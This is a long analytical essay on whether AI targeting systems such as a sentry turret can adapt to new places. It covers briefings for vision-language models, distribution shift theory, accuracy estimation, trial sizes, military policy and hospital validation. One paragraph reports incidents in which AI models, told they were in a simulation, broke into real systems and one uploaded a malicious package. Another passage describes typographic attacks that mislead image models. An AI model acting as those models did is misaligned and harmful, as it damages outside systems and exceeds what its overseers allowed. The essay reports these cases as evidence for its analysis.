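If the army needs somebody who knows the valley to choose the turret's default, it could also try giving the turret that person's knowledge. A newly posted sentry gets a briefing, and many AI models can now read one. On this view, the turret failed in the valley because nobody had told it about the herders. Others think people must decide whom to shoot, either because the decision takes more knowledge than anyone can put into a briefing or because a machine should never make it.

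### Hostility is not in the picture

Nobody can settle whether a man is an enemy by examining his photograph, the way a pathologist can settle whether a patient has a tumour by examining the tissue, because the answer depends on whose side he is on, what he is doing and how the law regards it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, protects civilians from attack except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also forbids attacks on enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to fight. From 200 metres, a casualty lying beside a rifle can look the same as a sniper. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that he is.

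Let c be everything relevant that the camera doesn't record, such as local custom or the current list of allies. A classifier that receives only the picture x can at best learn an average over the contexts in its training data:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c\mid x)$$

In a new place, the contexts occur in different proportions, so the average over contexts, P(y | x), can change even if P(y | x, c) is the same everywhere. A change that appears as concept shift for a camera-only classifier may therefore be covariate shift for one that also receives the context. For example, the input "green armband, militia now allied" has the same correct label before and after the militia changes sides.

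Telling a system its context helps only if the system has learned what that context implies. A network trained at one outpost has data on a single set of alliances and customs, whereas a model trained on much of the web's text has data on thousands of alliances and on why shepherds carry guns.

### How a model reads a briefing

An ordinary classifier is a fixed mapping f_θ(x), where x is the picture and θ is the set of numbers learned in training. A vision-language model computes f_θ(x, c), where c is text supplied with the picture. It turns each small patch of the picture and each word or part of a word in the text into a list of numbers. Its layers then update each list using the others, so the numbers for a patch that shows a rifle can depend on the word "farmers" in the briefing. Changing the text therefore changes how the network classifies pictures, even though θ stays the same.

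Companies already use this method to moderate text. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that read a written policy along with each post and reason in words before labelling it. A gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and change it the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI tested whether models could apply several policies to a post at once and get every label right. The larger model did so for 46% of the posts, compared with 43% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still do better.

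An earlier paper, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), measured how much the written policy itself contributes. It took a classifier that Meta had trained on one list of forbidden topics and tested it on posts that OpenAI had labelled under a different list. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the forbidden posts with fewer false alarms. The classifier scored 0.837 with its old list, 0.847 with OpenAI's list, and 0.872 when the prompt also described the topics and gave a few examples. The model did use what it read, but the improvement was modest. The two lists also covered similar topics, whereas a turret told that its main cue has changed meaning would have to make a much larger correction.

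### What one sentence is worth

Suppose an officer in the valley with the armed herders writes "farmers here carry rifles". Bayes' rule gives the probability that an ideal reader should assign to an armed person being hostile, after different briefings:

| What the briefing contains | Odds that an armed person is hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 30% of harmless people carry rifles | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
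| 1% of the people are hostile | 19 to 99 | 16% |
| Both facts | 3.2 to 99 | 3% |

Even with the exact percentage of farmers who carry rifles, the sentence about farmers lowers the probability only to 76%. Without that percentage, the model has to guess, and if it guesses one in ten, the probability is 90%. A reader who learns only how rare enemies are gets much closer to the truth. But an officer who has served in the valley for a year may not think to mention how rare they are, because the line about farmers seems the obvious one to write.

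Even the full briefing doesn't help the model tell armed enemies from armed herders. Suppose the model also takes each person's movement as input, and that moving from cover to cover is 19 times as common among enemies, whether or not they are armed. For an armed person who moves that way, the odds of being an enemy rise from about 1 to 31 to about 0.6 to 1, a probability of 38%. A well-informed model would still rate this person as more likely to be a herder.

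### Answers from memory

A model may also fail to use what it is shown or told. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. They asked leading models to count the stripes or legs. The models averaged 17% accuracy across seven kinds of picture, and most of their wrong answers were the correct number for the unaltered version. Telling the models to rely only on the picture improved accuracy by about two percentage points. Removing the background improved it by about 21, which suggests that familiar surroundings had been prompting the remembered answer.

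The models counted correctly in the unaltered pictures, but they could have answered from memory, so some of the errors may come from poor counting. The models also date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the herder poses a similar problem. A model trained on many photographs of armed men in war zones has to give enough weight to an unusual detail, such as the sheep, to change its usual answer.

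A model's training can also override what it is told. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a reasoning model that was told a surgeon was a boy's father and asked who the surgeon was to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was his mother, because a well-known riddle with nearly the same wording has that answer. A single example can't show how often this happens. But a model told that "the men with green armbands are now our allies" could make the same mistake if everything else it has read describes them as enemies.

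### When the briefing is wrong

Some of Anthropic's 2026 models made the opposite mistake and put too much trust in what they had been told. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

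Four incidents don't give an error rate, and these models were operating computers rather than judging pictures. They do show that capable models can keep following a false briefing when there is evidence against it. A turret would face the same problem if its briefing said that no civilians could enter the zone, as the SGR-A1's designers presumed. Suppose such briefings are right 99% of the time, and then a man walks in with a flock of sheep. If a flock appears on one day in 10,000 when the briefing is true and on one day in ten when it is false, the odds that the briefing is true become

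$$\frac{99}{1}\times\frac{0.0001}{0.1}\approx\frac{0.1}{1}$$

This is a probability of about 9%. A single flock should be enough for the turret to treat its briefing as unreliable and call a soldier. If it still treated the briefing as 99% reliable, it would classify the shepherd as an enemy.

A turret that can read can also be misled by text that its own side didn't write. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod with near certainty. An attacker might similarly wear a sign that says "medic". Engineers can train a model to treat writing in the scene as less reliable than its briefing, but the model can't simply ignore that writing, because real medics wear signs too.

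### The case for leaving the judgement to people

In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 column, the computer scientist Peter Denning and the defence analyst John Arquilla argue that machines can't read context at all. They say people share a "background of obviousness", things so plain to them that nobody states them, so these things can't become rules or training examples. They add that a neural network's rules are fixed once training ends, that retraining is too slow for a changing situation, and that the network can't detect when someone is using it in the wrong setting. They would therefore leave tasks that depend on context to people and use machines for tasks that depend on speed, such as searching through millions of possibilities.

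Their point about retraining is much weaker now, because a model given a briefing can change its answer in seconds. Models trained on web text have also learned many things that people rarely spell out. But the background of obviousness is still a problem for whoever writes the briefing, who may not think to mention that herders carry rifles because everyone in the valley knows it.

Stadelmann and colleagues give a military example of this. A system ranks possible targets and gives one site a high score because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts. An analyst knows that the same pattern of activity now comes from a civilian supply operation that started after the training data was collected. The system has recognised the pattern correctly, but the pattern no longer indicates a hostile site.

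The analyst could have typed this into the system beforehand, but only if she had known it would matter. A person can recall a fact that changes a picture's meaning after seeing the picture, whereas someone writing a briefing has to anticipate which facts will be needed. A model could narrow this gap by prompting the user with questions such as "Who uses this road in spring?", but only if it can detect that it lacks the answer.

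Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee that the person will exercise judgement. Stadelmann and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people with no real say in a decision become bored and approve whatever the machine recommends. Suppose the turret and a soldier at the outpost each mistake 5% of harmless people for enemies and miss 5% of enemies, and the turret fires only if both identify an enemy. If their mistakes are independent, they will both mistake only 0.25% of harmless people for enemies, but they will let 9.75% of enemies through. If the soldier approves everything the turret flags, the false alarm rate is 5%, the same as without the soldier.

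To prevent this, Stadelmann and colleagues propose "co-learning", in which a team and its system train together in realistic exercises. The soldiers learn where the system is unreliable, and engineers use recordings of the exercises to adjust the system to the team. They acknowledge that the details for combat are speculative. Co-learning would also create a new transfer problem, since the system would be adapted to one team and one training ground.

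The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its case less on accuracy. Its *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) points out that someone who activates such a weapon doesn't choose the particular target, or the exact time and place of the attack, because the weapon strikes whatever matches a general "target profile". The ICRC holds that the laws of war require people to judge each attack in its own circumstances, and that sensors and software shouldn't replace human decisions about life and death. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It would allow the rest only against targets that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, where there are no civilians, and under human supervision.

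These rules would prohibit a turret that selected people as targets by itself, even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Someone who accepts the ICRC's ethical argument can therefore reject such a turret without waiting for better tests of vision-language models, but someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths needs those tests to decide.

### How well soldiers judge

Soldiers also misidentify people, sometimes with plenty of context available. Denning and Arquilla's main example is a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In their account, an algorithm tagged a car as a likely suicide bomber's, and a human operator had a doubt but no time to resolve it. When the US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented his review that November, he attributed the mistake mainly to errors in execution, confirmation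 bias and breakdowns in communication. US forces had followed the car for about eight hours before the strike, so they had time to gather context, but they misread it. The case is therefore at least as much a warning about human judgement as about algorithms.

The best-known figures on friendly fire come from the 1991 Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress, reported in *Who Goes There* (1993) that friendly fire had killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24%. That is much too high to treat human judgement as a safe standard. But it can't be compared with the turret's 5%, because it is a share of deaths, not decisions. If the enemy had killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 deaths would have been 3% of the total. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how often soldiers saw a friendly unit and correctly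 held their fire, which nobody recorded. The figure also leaves out civilians.

Mistakes also spread differently among models than among soldiers. One nervous sentry may shoot a herder, but his replacement may not. If an army installs the same model with the same briefing in 200 turrets, all of them are likely to make the same mistake at about the same time. Once the army discovers the mistake, however, it can correct all 200 within hours.

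### The rules in December 2026

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". That phrase had never appeared in the department's policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the revision.

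Parts of the 2023 version resemble a validity domain. According to Gallego (2026), a US senator and former Marine, it has served to ensure that these weapons work as intended and "are geographically delimited in use". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to stop or request input from its operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that operators must be trained to understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions.

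Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defences of manned bases, but only if they fire at objects such as incoming missiles, so a turret that selected people as targets would need approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". It also quotes a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. A law now requires the department to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days and to give its reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

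On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and then review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, so a new version may already have replaced the 2023 text. Senator Gallego warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might manipulate the weapons to trigger such incidents.

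The Pentagon is also expanding its use of these weapons. It plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

A turret that only advised a soldier might escape the strictest rules, even if the soldier approved everything it suggested. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover both the software that selects targets and the drone or gun that strikes them. American allies describe the human role in different terms. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases don't specify how much time a soldier needs to look at a picture, or what he must know about the place.

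No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The latest UN-backed talks, held in Geneva under a 128-country convention on conventional weapons, ended on 21 November 2026. The countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations. Decisions under the convention need consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The countries have not settled the legal status of the agreed "instrument", so in 2028 they could still disagree about whether it should be binding. Meanwhile, the general laws of war apply, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

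In June the US Senate's armed services committee approved a draft law that would define human judgement more closely. Liang reports that it would require supervision, a way to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

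### A test with paired scenes

Testers could settle much of the technical question by showing a system the same pictures with different briefings. For example, two scenes could show the same man with a green armband approaching, with the militia described as hostile in one briefing and allied in the other. A classifier that ignores the briefing gives the same answer to both, so it scores 50% on single scenes but never gets both scenes in a pair right. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs, and only a system that uses the briefing can reliably do better.

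The briefings should also vary in how directly they state the decisive fact, and some of them should be false:

| Briefing | Picture | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "Herders here carry rifles, and enemies are rare" | Armed man with sheep | Treat him as probably harmless |
| "The flocks came down from the hills this week" | Armed man with sheep | Infer that he may be a herder |
| "The road was resurfaced in May" | Armed man with sheep | Give the same answer as without the briefing |
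| "No civilians can enter this zone" | Family with a handcart | Doubt the briefing and call a soldier |

The scenes should come from places that supplied none of the training data, and should include people who surrender, people who are wounded and enemies in disguise. Soldiers should see the same recordings, with the same briefings and few seconds to decide. Testers should count wrongly flagged civilians and missed enemies separately. If the true rates of getting whole pairs right were 90% for the model and 85% for the soldiers, testing each on about 680 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

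If models matched soldiers even when the briefing only hinted at the decisive fact, Denning and Arquilla's claim that machines can't read context would be wrong for this task. If models did well only with explicit briefings, the army would still need someone to work out which facts to include. Testers would have to keep the scenes secret until the test so that none leak into a model's training data.

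## Can performance in a new place be known in advance?

An army with 200 outposts would like to test its turret at one of them and calculate from the results how well it will work at the other 199. If that calculation were reliable, engineers could widen the turret's validity domain using only unlabelled pictures from each new place. Otherwise, soldiers have to run a trial at every site and find out whether each person pictured was a friend or a foe. Hospitals that buy an X-ray classifier face the same choice.

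### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a move. If a classifier h comes from an old setting S, its error in a new setting T satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here ε(h) is the share of cases that h gets wrong. The middle term, ½d, compares the inputs in the two settings. Two rules the classifier could have learned may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, in S plus in T, that any one of these rules can achieve.

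The proof compares h with the best single rule, h*. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. The error of h in the new setting is therefore at most its error in the old setting, plus ½d, plus the errors of h* in the two settings, which sum to λ.

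If the turret's only input is whether a person carries a rifle, it has four possible rules: flag armed people, flag unarmed people, flag everyone or flag no one. Any two of these rules disagree about armed people, unarmed people or everyone, so ½d is the change in the share of people with rifles. That share is 50% at the outpost, about 6% in the valley without herders and about 31% in the valley with them.

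| | Valley | Valley with armed herders |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the outpost | 5% | 5% |
| Difference in inputs, ½d | 44% | 19% |
| λ | 10% | 35% |
| Upper limit on the error | 59% | 59% |
| Actual error | 5% | 30% |

The limit holds in both valleys and is 59% in each, even though the error rate stays the same after one move and becomes six times as high after the other. The part of the limit that engineers can measure without labels is misleading here. The herders bring the share of rifles closer to the outpost's, so the inputs look more familiar even though the classifier does worse. Only λ reflects the extra errors, and engineers need labels from the valley to calculate it.

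Giving the turret a richer set of rules to choose from can make the damage from the shift detectable in unlabelled pictures. Suppose the camera also records conduct, which coincides with the rifle at the outpost and is still wrong about only 5% of people in the valley. Then λ is at most 10%. The rifle and conduct rules never disagree at the outpost, but they disagree about at least a quarter of the people in the valley, and engineers can count those disagreements without knowing who is friend or foe. They still have to assume that some rule the turret could learn works in both places.

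If the militia changes sides and its men are a fifth of the people who pass, any rule misclassifies them either before the change or after it, so λ is at least 20%. The pictures haven't changed, so ½d is zero.

In practice, engineers estimate d with a second classifier that tells the two places' pictures apart, as they do for importance weights. The better it does, the larger d is. The near-perfect hospital identifier in the X-ray study puts ½d close to its maximum of 100% for networks that flexible. The limit then allows any error at all. Working from a sample of m pictures from each place also adds a margin of

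$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where 1 − δ is the desired confidence and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10 and 100,000 pictures from each place, the margin at 95% confidence is still 20 percentage points.

Theorists have since tightened the limit, but according to Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, λ is unavoidable in the worst case and generally can't be estimated without labels from the new setting. The paper studies algorithms that receive labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and either return a classifier with a guarantee or reject the new setting. The usual guarantee is an error of at most λ plus the lowest error that any rule reaches in the old setting, with a small allowance for sampling.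 At an outpost where nothing has changed, that allows an error of 15% for a turret that could achieve 5%. Stavropoulos removes the old-setting error from the guarantee, which lowers the limit to 10%. But such an algorithm has to accept any new setting where the inputs are unchanged, so it would accept the outpost even after the militia had changed sides.

### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

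Real classifiers often behave far more regularly than this theory requires. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on held-back data from their training setting and on data from another setting. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the points in many cases fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy in the new setting that the line accounts for.

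| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | A fresh collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A fresh collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained networks | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
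| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Such a line helps a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't give her the accuracy to expect, because the new scores can be well below the old ones. Somebody has to test a few models on labelled data from the new setting to find the line's slope and height. Suppose one classifier scores 90% at the outpost and 80% in the valley, and another scores 95% and 88%. The line through them predicts that a third, with 98% at the outpost, will score about 94% in the valley. But somebody could test the third classifier directly on the same labelled pictures, so the line saves hardly any work.

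Miller and colleagues also found cases with no clear linear relationship between accuracy in the training setting and accuracy in a new one. One was detecting tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate in the training setting scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs.

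On the same slides, a classifier's accuracy can improve at the hospitals it was trained on while getting worse at a new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues took ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. With more passes, accuracy at the training hospitals tended to rise very slightly while accuracy at the new hospital fell. The pattern became obvious when the researchers added thousands of classifiers trained to rely on different features. They found similar reversals, of varying strength, in four of five other data sets.

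They argue that earlier studies missed the reversal by comparing different architectures, which often behave alike, and by sampling too few stages of training. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, their plot no longer showed the reversal. A local cue that misleads in the new place, as the rifle does among the herders, would produce such a reversal.

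Mistakes in the training labels can have the same effect. In experiments with coloured digits and satellite images, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found the usual upward line when the labels were clean, but a downward one when many labels were wrong and the networks trained long enough to fit them. On the satellite images, stopping the training early kept the slope upward. The soldiers who labelled the outpost's recordings will have made mistakes too, so the army can't assume that the classifier that is most accurate at home is the best one to move.

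An upward line can also hide a group on which the better models do worse. Suppose herders are 5% of the people in a valley. One classifier gets 90% of the others and 80% of the herders right, for an average of 89.5%. A second gets 96% of the others and 20% of the herders right. Its average is higher, at 92.2%, but it is much more dangerous to herders.

Salaudeen and colleagues found a large group of chest X-rays in which the relation reversed, and simple checks would have missed it. The share of X-rays with no abnormal finding was nearly the same in the group (39%) as overall (38%). The researchers also tried selecting the pictures least like the training pictures, but this consistently failed to find such groups, because an X-ray can look ordinary while containing a misleading cue.

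### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled pictures

Other methods use the classifier's behaviour in the new place. One sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it in the original setting equals the classifier's accuracy. The share of new pictures above the same threshold is the forecast accuracy. Another trains several models and counts how often they agree. A third measures accuracy on the old labelled data after importance weighting. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such estimates commonly assume covariate shift.

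The herders break that assumption for a turret that classifies people only by whether they carry a rifle. The turret assigns 95% confidence to every label, hostile or harmless, so its average confidence is 95% everywhere. Importance weighting also gives an accuracy estimate of 95%, because the rule was wrong about 5% of armed people and 5% of unarmed people at the outpost. The true accuracy in the valley is 70%. Measuring how often several models agree doesn't help if they all learned the same rule.

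*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on evidence from the model under test, whose predictions become biased after a shift. It adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. This could expose the turret's mistake, unless the second model also labels anyone carrying a rifle as hostile.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods using 1,444 models and 29 data sets. It counted a method as effective on a data set if the method's ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with their true ranking.

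| New data | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruptions | 9 |
| Objects against different backgrounds | 9 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 4 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 1 |
| Animals at other camera sites (two data sets) | 0 |
| Faces of blond men | 0 |

The methods went wrong on blond men because most blond people in the training photographs were women, so the models tended to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. To check whether small groups alone were the problem, Yu and colleagues split another data set by subject, which created groups without a strong spurious cue. Five methods they tried there mostly worked well. The failures therefore seem to come from the spurious cue, which is also the turret's problem. Even a method that works well in this comparison only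 ranks models, and it could rank them perfectly while overestimating each model's accuracy by 20 points.

### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns such estimates into a formal test. The filter takes a batch of unlabelled pictures from a new user and tests whether the classifier's accuracy on them is at most a chosen margin m below its accuracy in its original setting. It assesses the batch as a whole rather than each picture separately, as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would.

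The filter first computes 12 signals from the classifier's output for each picture, such as the highest confidence, the gap between the top two scores and how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. The maker then uses labelled pictures from home, separate from the training and test sets, to fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the classifier is right. For a picture x with signals s(x), the estimated chance of a right answer is

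$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot s(x)+b)}}$$

where the fitting sets the weights w and the constant b. The average of p over a batch estimates the accuracy on it. The filter computes this average for the home test set and for the user's pictures, and compares them with a one-sided Welch's t-test:

$$t=\frac{\bar p_{\text{new}}-\bar p_{\text{home}}+m}{\sqrt{s_{\text{new}}^2/n_{\text{new}}+s_{\text{home}}^2/n_{\text{home}}}}$$

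Here s is the standard deviation of the estimates in a batch and n is the number of pictures. The test assumes that the classifier is worse than the margin allows unless the evidence shows otherwise. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures in each batch, the standard deviation is 0.1, the home estimate is 95% and the margin is three points. If the new estimate is 94%, t is 4.5, well above the usual cut-off of about 1.65, and the filter outputs "suitable". If the new estimate is 92.5%, t is 1.1 and the filter outputs "inconclusive", even though 92.5% is within the margin. The filter never outputs "unsuitable", because a low t can result from either too small a sample or too weak a classifier.

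Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with a margin of zero. In the roughly 8,400 where the true accuracy had fallen by more than three points, the filter never output "suitable". Where accuracy had risen by more than three points, it output "suitable" over 80% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than 29,000 independent experiments would be, because the experiments reuse 46 batches of user pictures and three training runs of one classifier in many combinations.

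The guarantee also depends on calibration, meaning that the regression's estimates must match the true accuracy in the new place or miss it by a known amount. Pouget and colleagues say that without this they can't guarantee any limit on wrong "suitable" results. For the rifle-only turret, the signals are the same in the valley with the herders as at the outpost, so the estimate stays at 95% and the filter outputs "suitable" for a classifier that is 70% accurate there.

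The paper offers a correction. The maker collects a small labelled sample from the user and adjusts the margin to

$$m'=m+\Delta_{\text{home}}-\Delta_{\text{new}}$$

where Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. In the valley, Δ_new is 25 points, so a margin of three becomes −22. The estimate would have to beat the outpost's by 22 points, which is impossible when the outpost's is 95%, so the filter no longer outputs "suitable". But whoever has the labelled sample has already seen that the turret is right only about 70% of the time. The satellite experiments did not use the correction, because a reliable labelled sample may be unavailable in practice.

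Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shift and average accuracy, and say that the filter doesn't address safety-critical uses in which individual decisions matter. Even a correct verdict of "suitable" could mislead the army, because accuracy also holds steady in the valley without herders, where most of the turret's alarms are false. A steady estimate is therefore a poor reason to install a classifier in a new place, though a drop in the estimate is a good reason not to.

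### How many people a trial needs

A trial with labelled cases from the new place measures the error there directly, and the arithmetic for its size is simple. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three. No errors in 300 cases puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, since a higher rate would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. A single error raises the number of cases needed for the same conclusion to about 470, and two errors raise it to about 630. The cases also have to be independent and typical of the place. Thirty herders who each pass ten times provide less evidence than 300 different people.

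A gross failure shows up much sooner. In the valley with the herders, the turret would misclassify about nine of the first 30 people, compared with one or two at the outpost. Even an afternoon's trial could be enough to rule out using it there.

The rate of missed enemies is much harder to measure. If 1% of people are hostile, soldiers will observe 300 harmless people among the first 303 or so who pass, but they will need about 30,000 encounters to observe 300 hostile ones. Estimating the turret's expected 5% miss rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes a similar number of hostile people, about 290. If 100 people pass each day, the trial will last around 300 days, and the valley may have changed by the end of it.

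Soldiers can't shorten the work by identifying only the people the turret flags, because the enemies it misses are among the people it doesn't flag. In the valley without herders, for every 10,000 people, there are five missed enemies among the 9,410 it doesn't flag. Checking only flagged people is enough to measure precision, though. Estimating a precision of 16% to within four points takes about 320 flagged people, which requires roughly 5,500 people to pass the turret.

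The army could instead have its own soldiers play the enemy, and collect 300 staged approaches in a few days. That would test whether the turret recognises enemies who look and move as the army expects, but not whether it recognises enemies who use tactics the army didn't anticipate.

### Local trials in medicine

Medicine has gone furthest towards testing classifiers at each site. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, criticises the use of external validation as the de facto test before deployment while studies of how useful a model is in practice are rare, and calls for recurring local validation instead. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and methods of measurement differ from place to place and change over time, so a good result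 at one outside hospital doesn't establish how well the model will do at the next.

External validation is still useful. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* describes it as particularly important for models meant to work beyond one institution, and recommends matching the amount of testing to how widely a hospital will use a model and how much harm the model could do. A maker that sells to hundreds of hospitals needs to know how much performance varies between them, while each hospital needs to know how well the model performs there.

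*ESR Essentials*, which advises European radiologists, recommends that hospitals test AI tools on their own scans and patients even if the tool has a CE mark, which shows that it meets the European Union's requirements for sale. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* adds that hospitals should adjust the alarm threshold where necessary and keep monitoring the tool after installation. Before relying on a model, a hospital can record its answers for current patients without showing them to the treating doctors. An army could test the turret this way with its gun disconnected.

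Hospital trials are often small for the error rates they need to measure. A radiologist quoted in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* says a Swedish hospital reviewed "a hundred or up to a thousand cases" before installing a system. By the rule of three, a perfect score would limit the error rate to 3% with a hundred cases and 0.3% with a thousand. But the limit for a rare kind of patient depends on how many such patients are in the sample. The test set in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, had only four cancers of the lowest grade. Getting all four right would still be compatible with an error rate of 50%. The study warns that results may differ in laboratories with more low-grade cancers. It recommends that each laboratory test the tool on its own slides and repeat the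 test after material changes to staining, scanner or software.

Most of the cost of testing a model locally is skilled labour. For language models that extract information from psychiatric notes, *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* suggests at least 100 local notes, each labelled independently by two qualified clinicians. As an example of a minimum standard, it says a model should find 85% of the notes about self-harm. If 5% of the notes mention self-harm, 100 notes will include about five such cases, and a model that finds all five could still have a true rate of only 55%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 85%, the model must find 19 cases without a miss, which requires about 380 notes, or 760 readings by clinicians. The guide also treats any change to the model's prompt as a significant update, so a hospital that repeated the trial after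 each of four changes in a year would need more than 3,000 further readings.

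## Who should state a model's limits, and do users heed them?

A trial in the valley would show how often the turret makes mistakes there. The soldier beside the gun needs that figure and what the developer knows about its recordings, so somebody has to write both down. The developer, the army unit that uses the turret, or a government regulator could take responsibility for this.

### What each party knows

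The argument for having the developer state a model's limits is that nobody else has seen the training data. Only the turret's makers can report that they recorded nobody at dusk, or that soldiers at a single post supplied all the labels. But disclosing limits can reduce sales, and in military work the reliability figures may be secret. Greg Jamieson, a University of Toronto researcher who studies targeting aids for soldiers, told Motherboard that people don't want to disclose how reliable their systems are because the information is sensitive.

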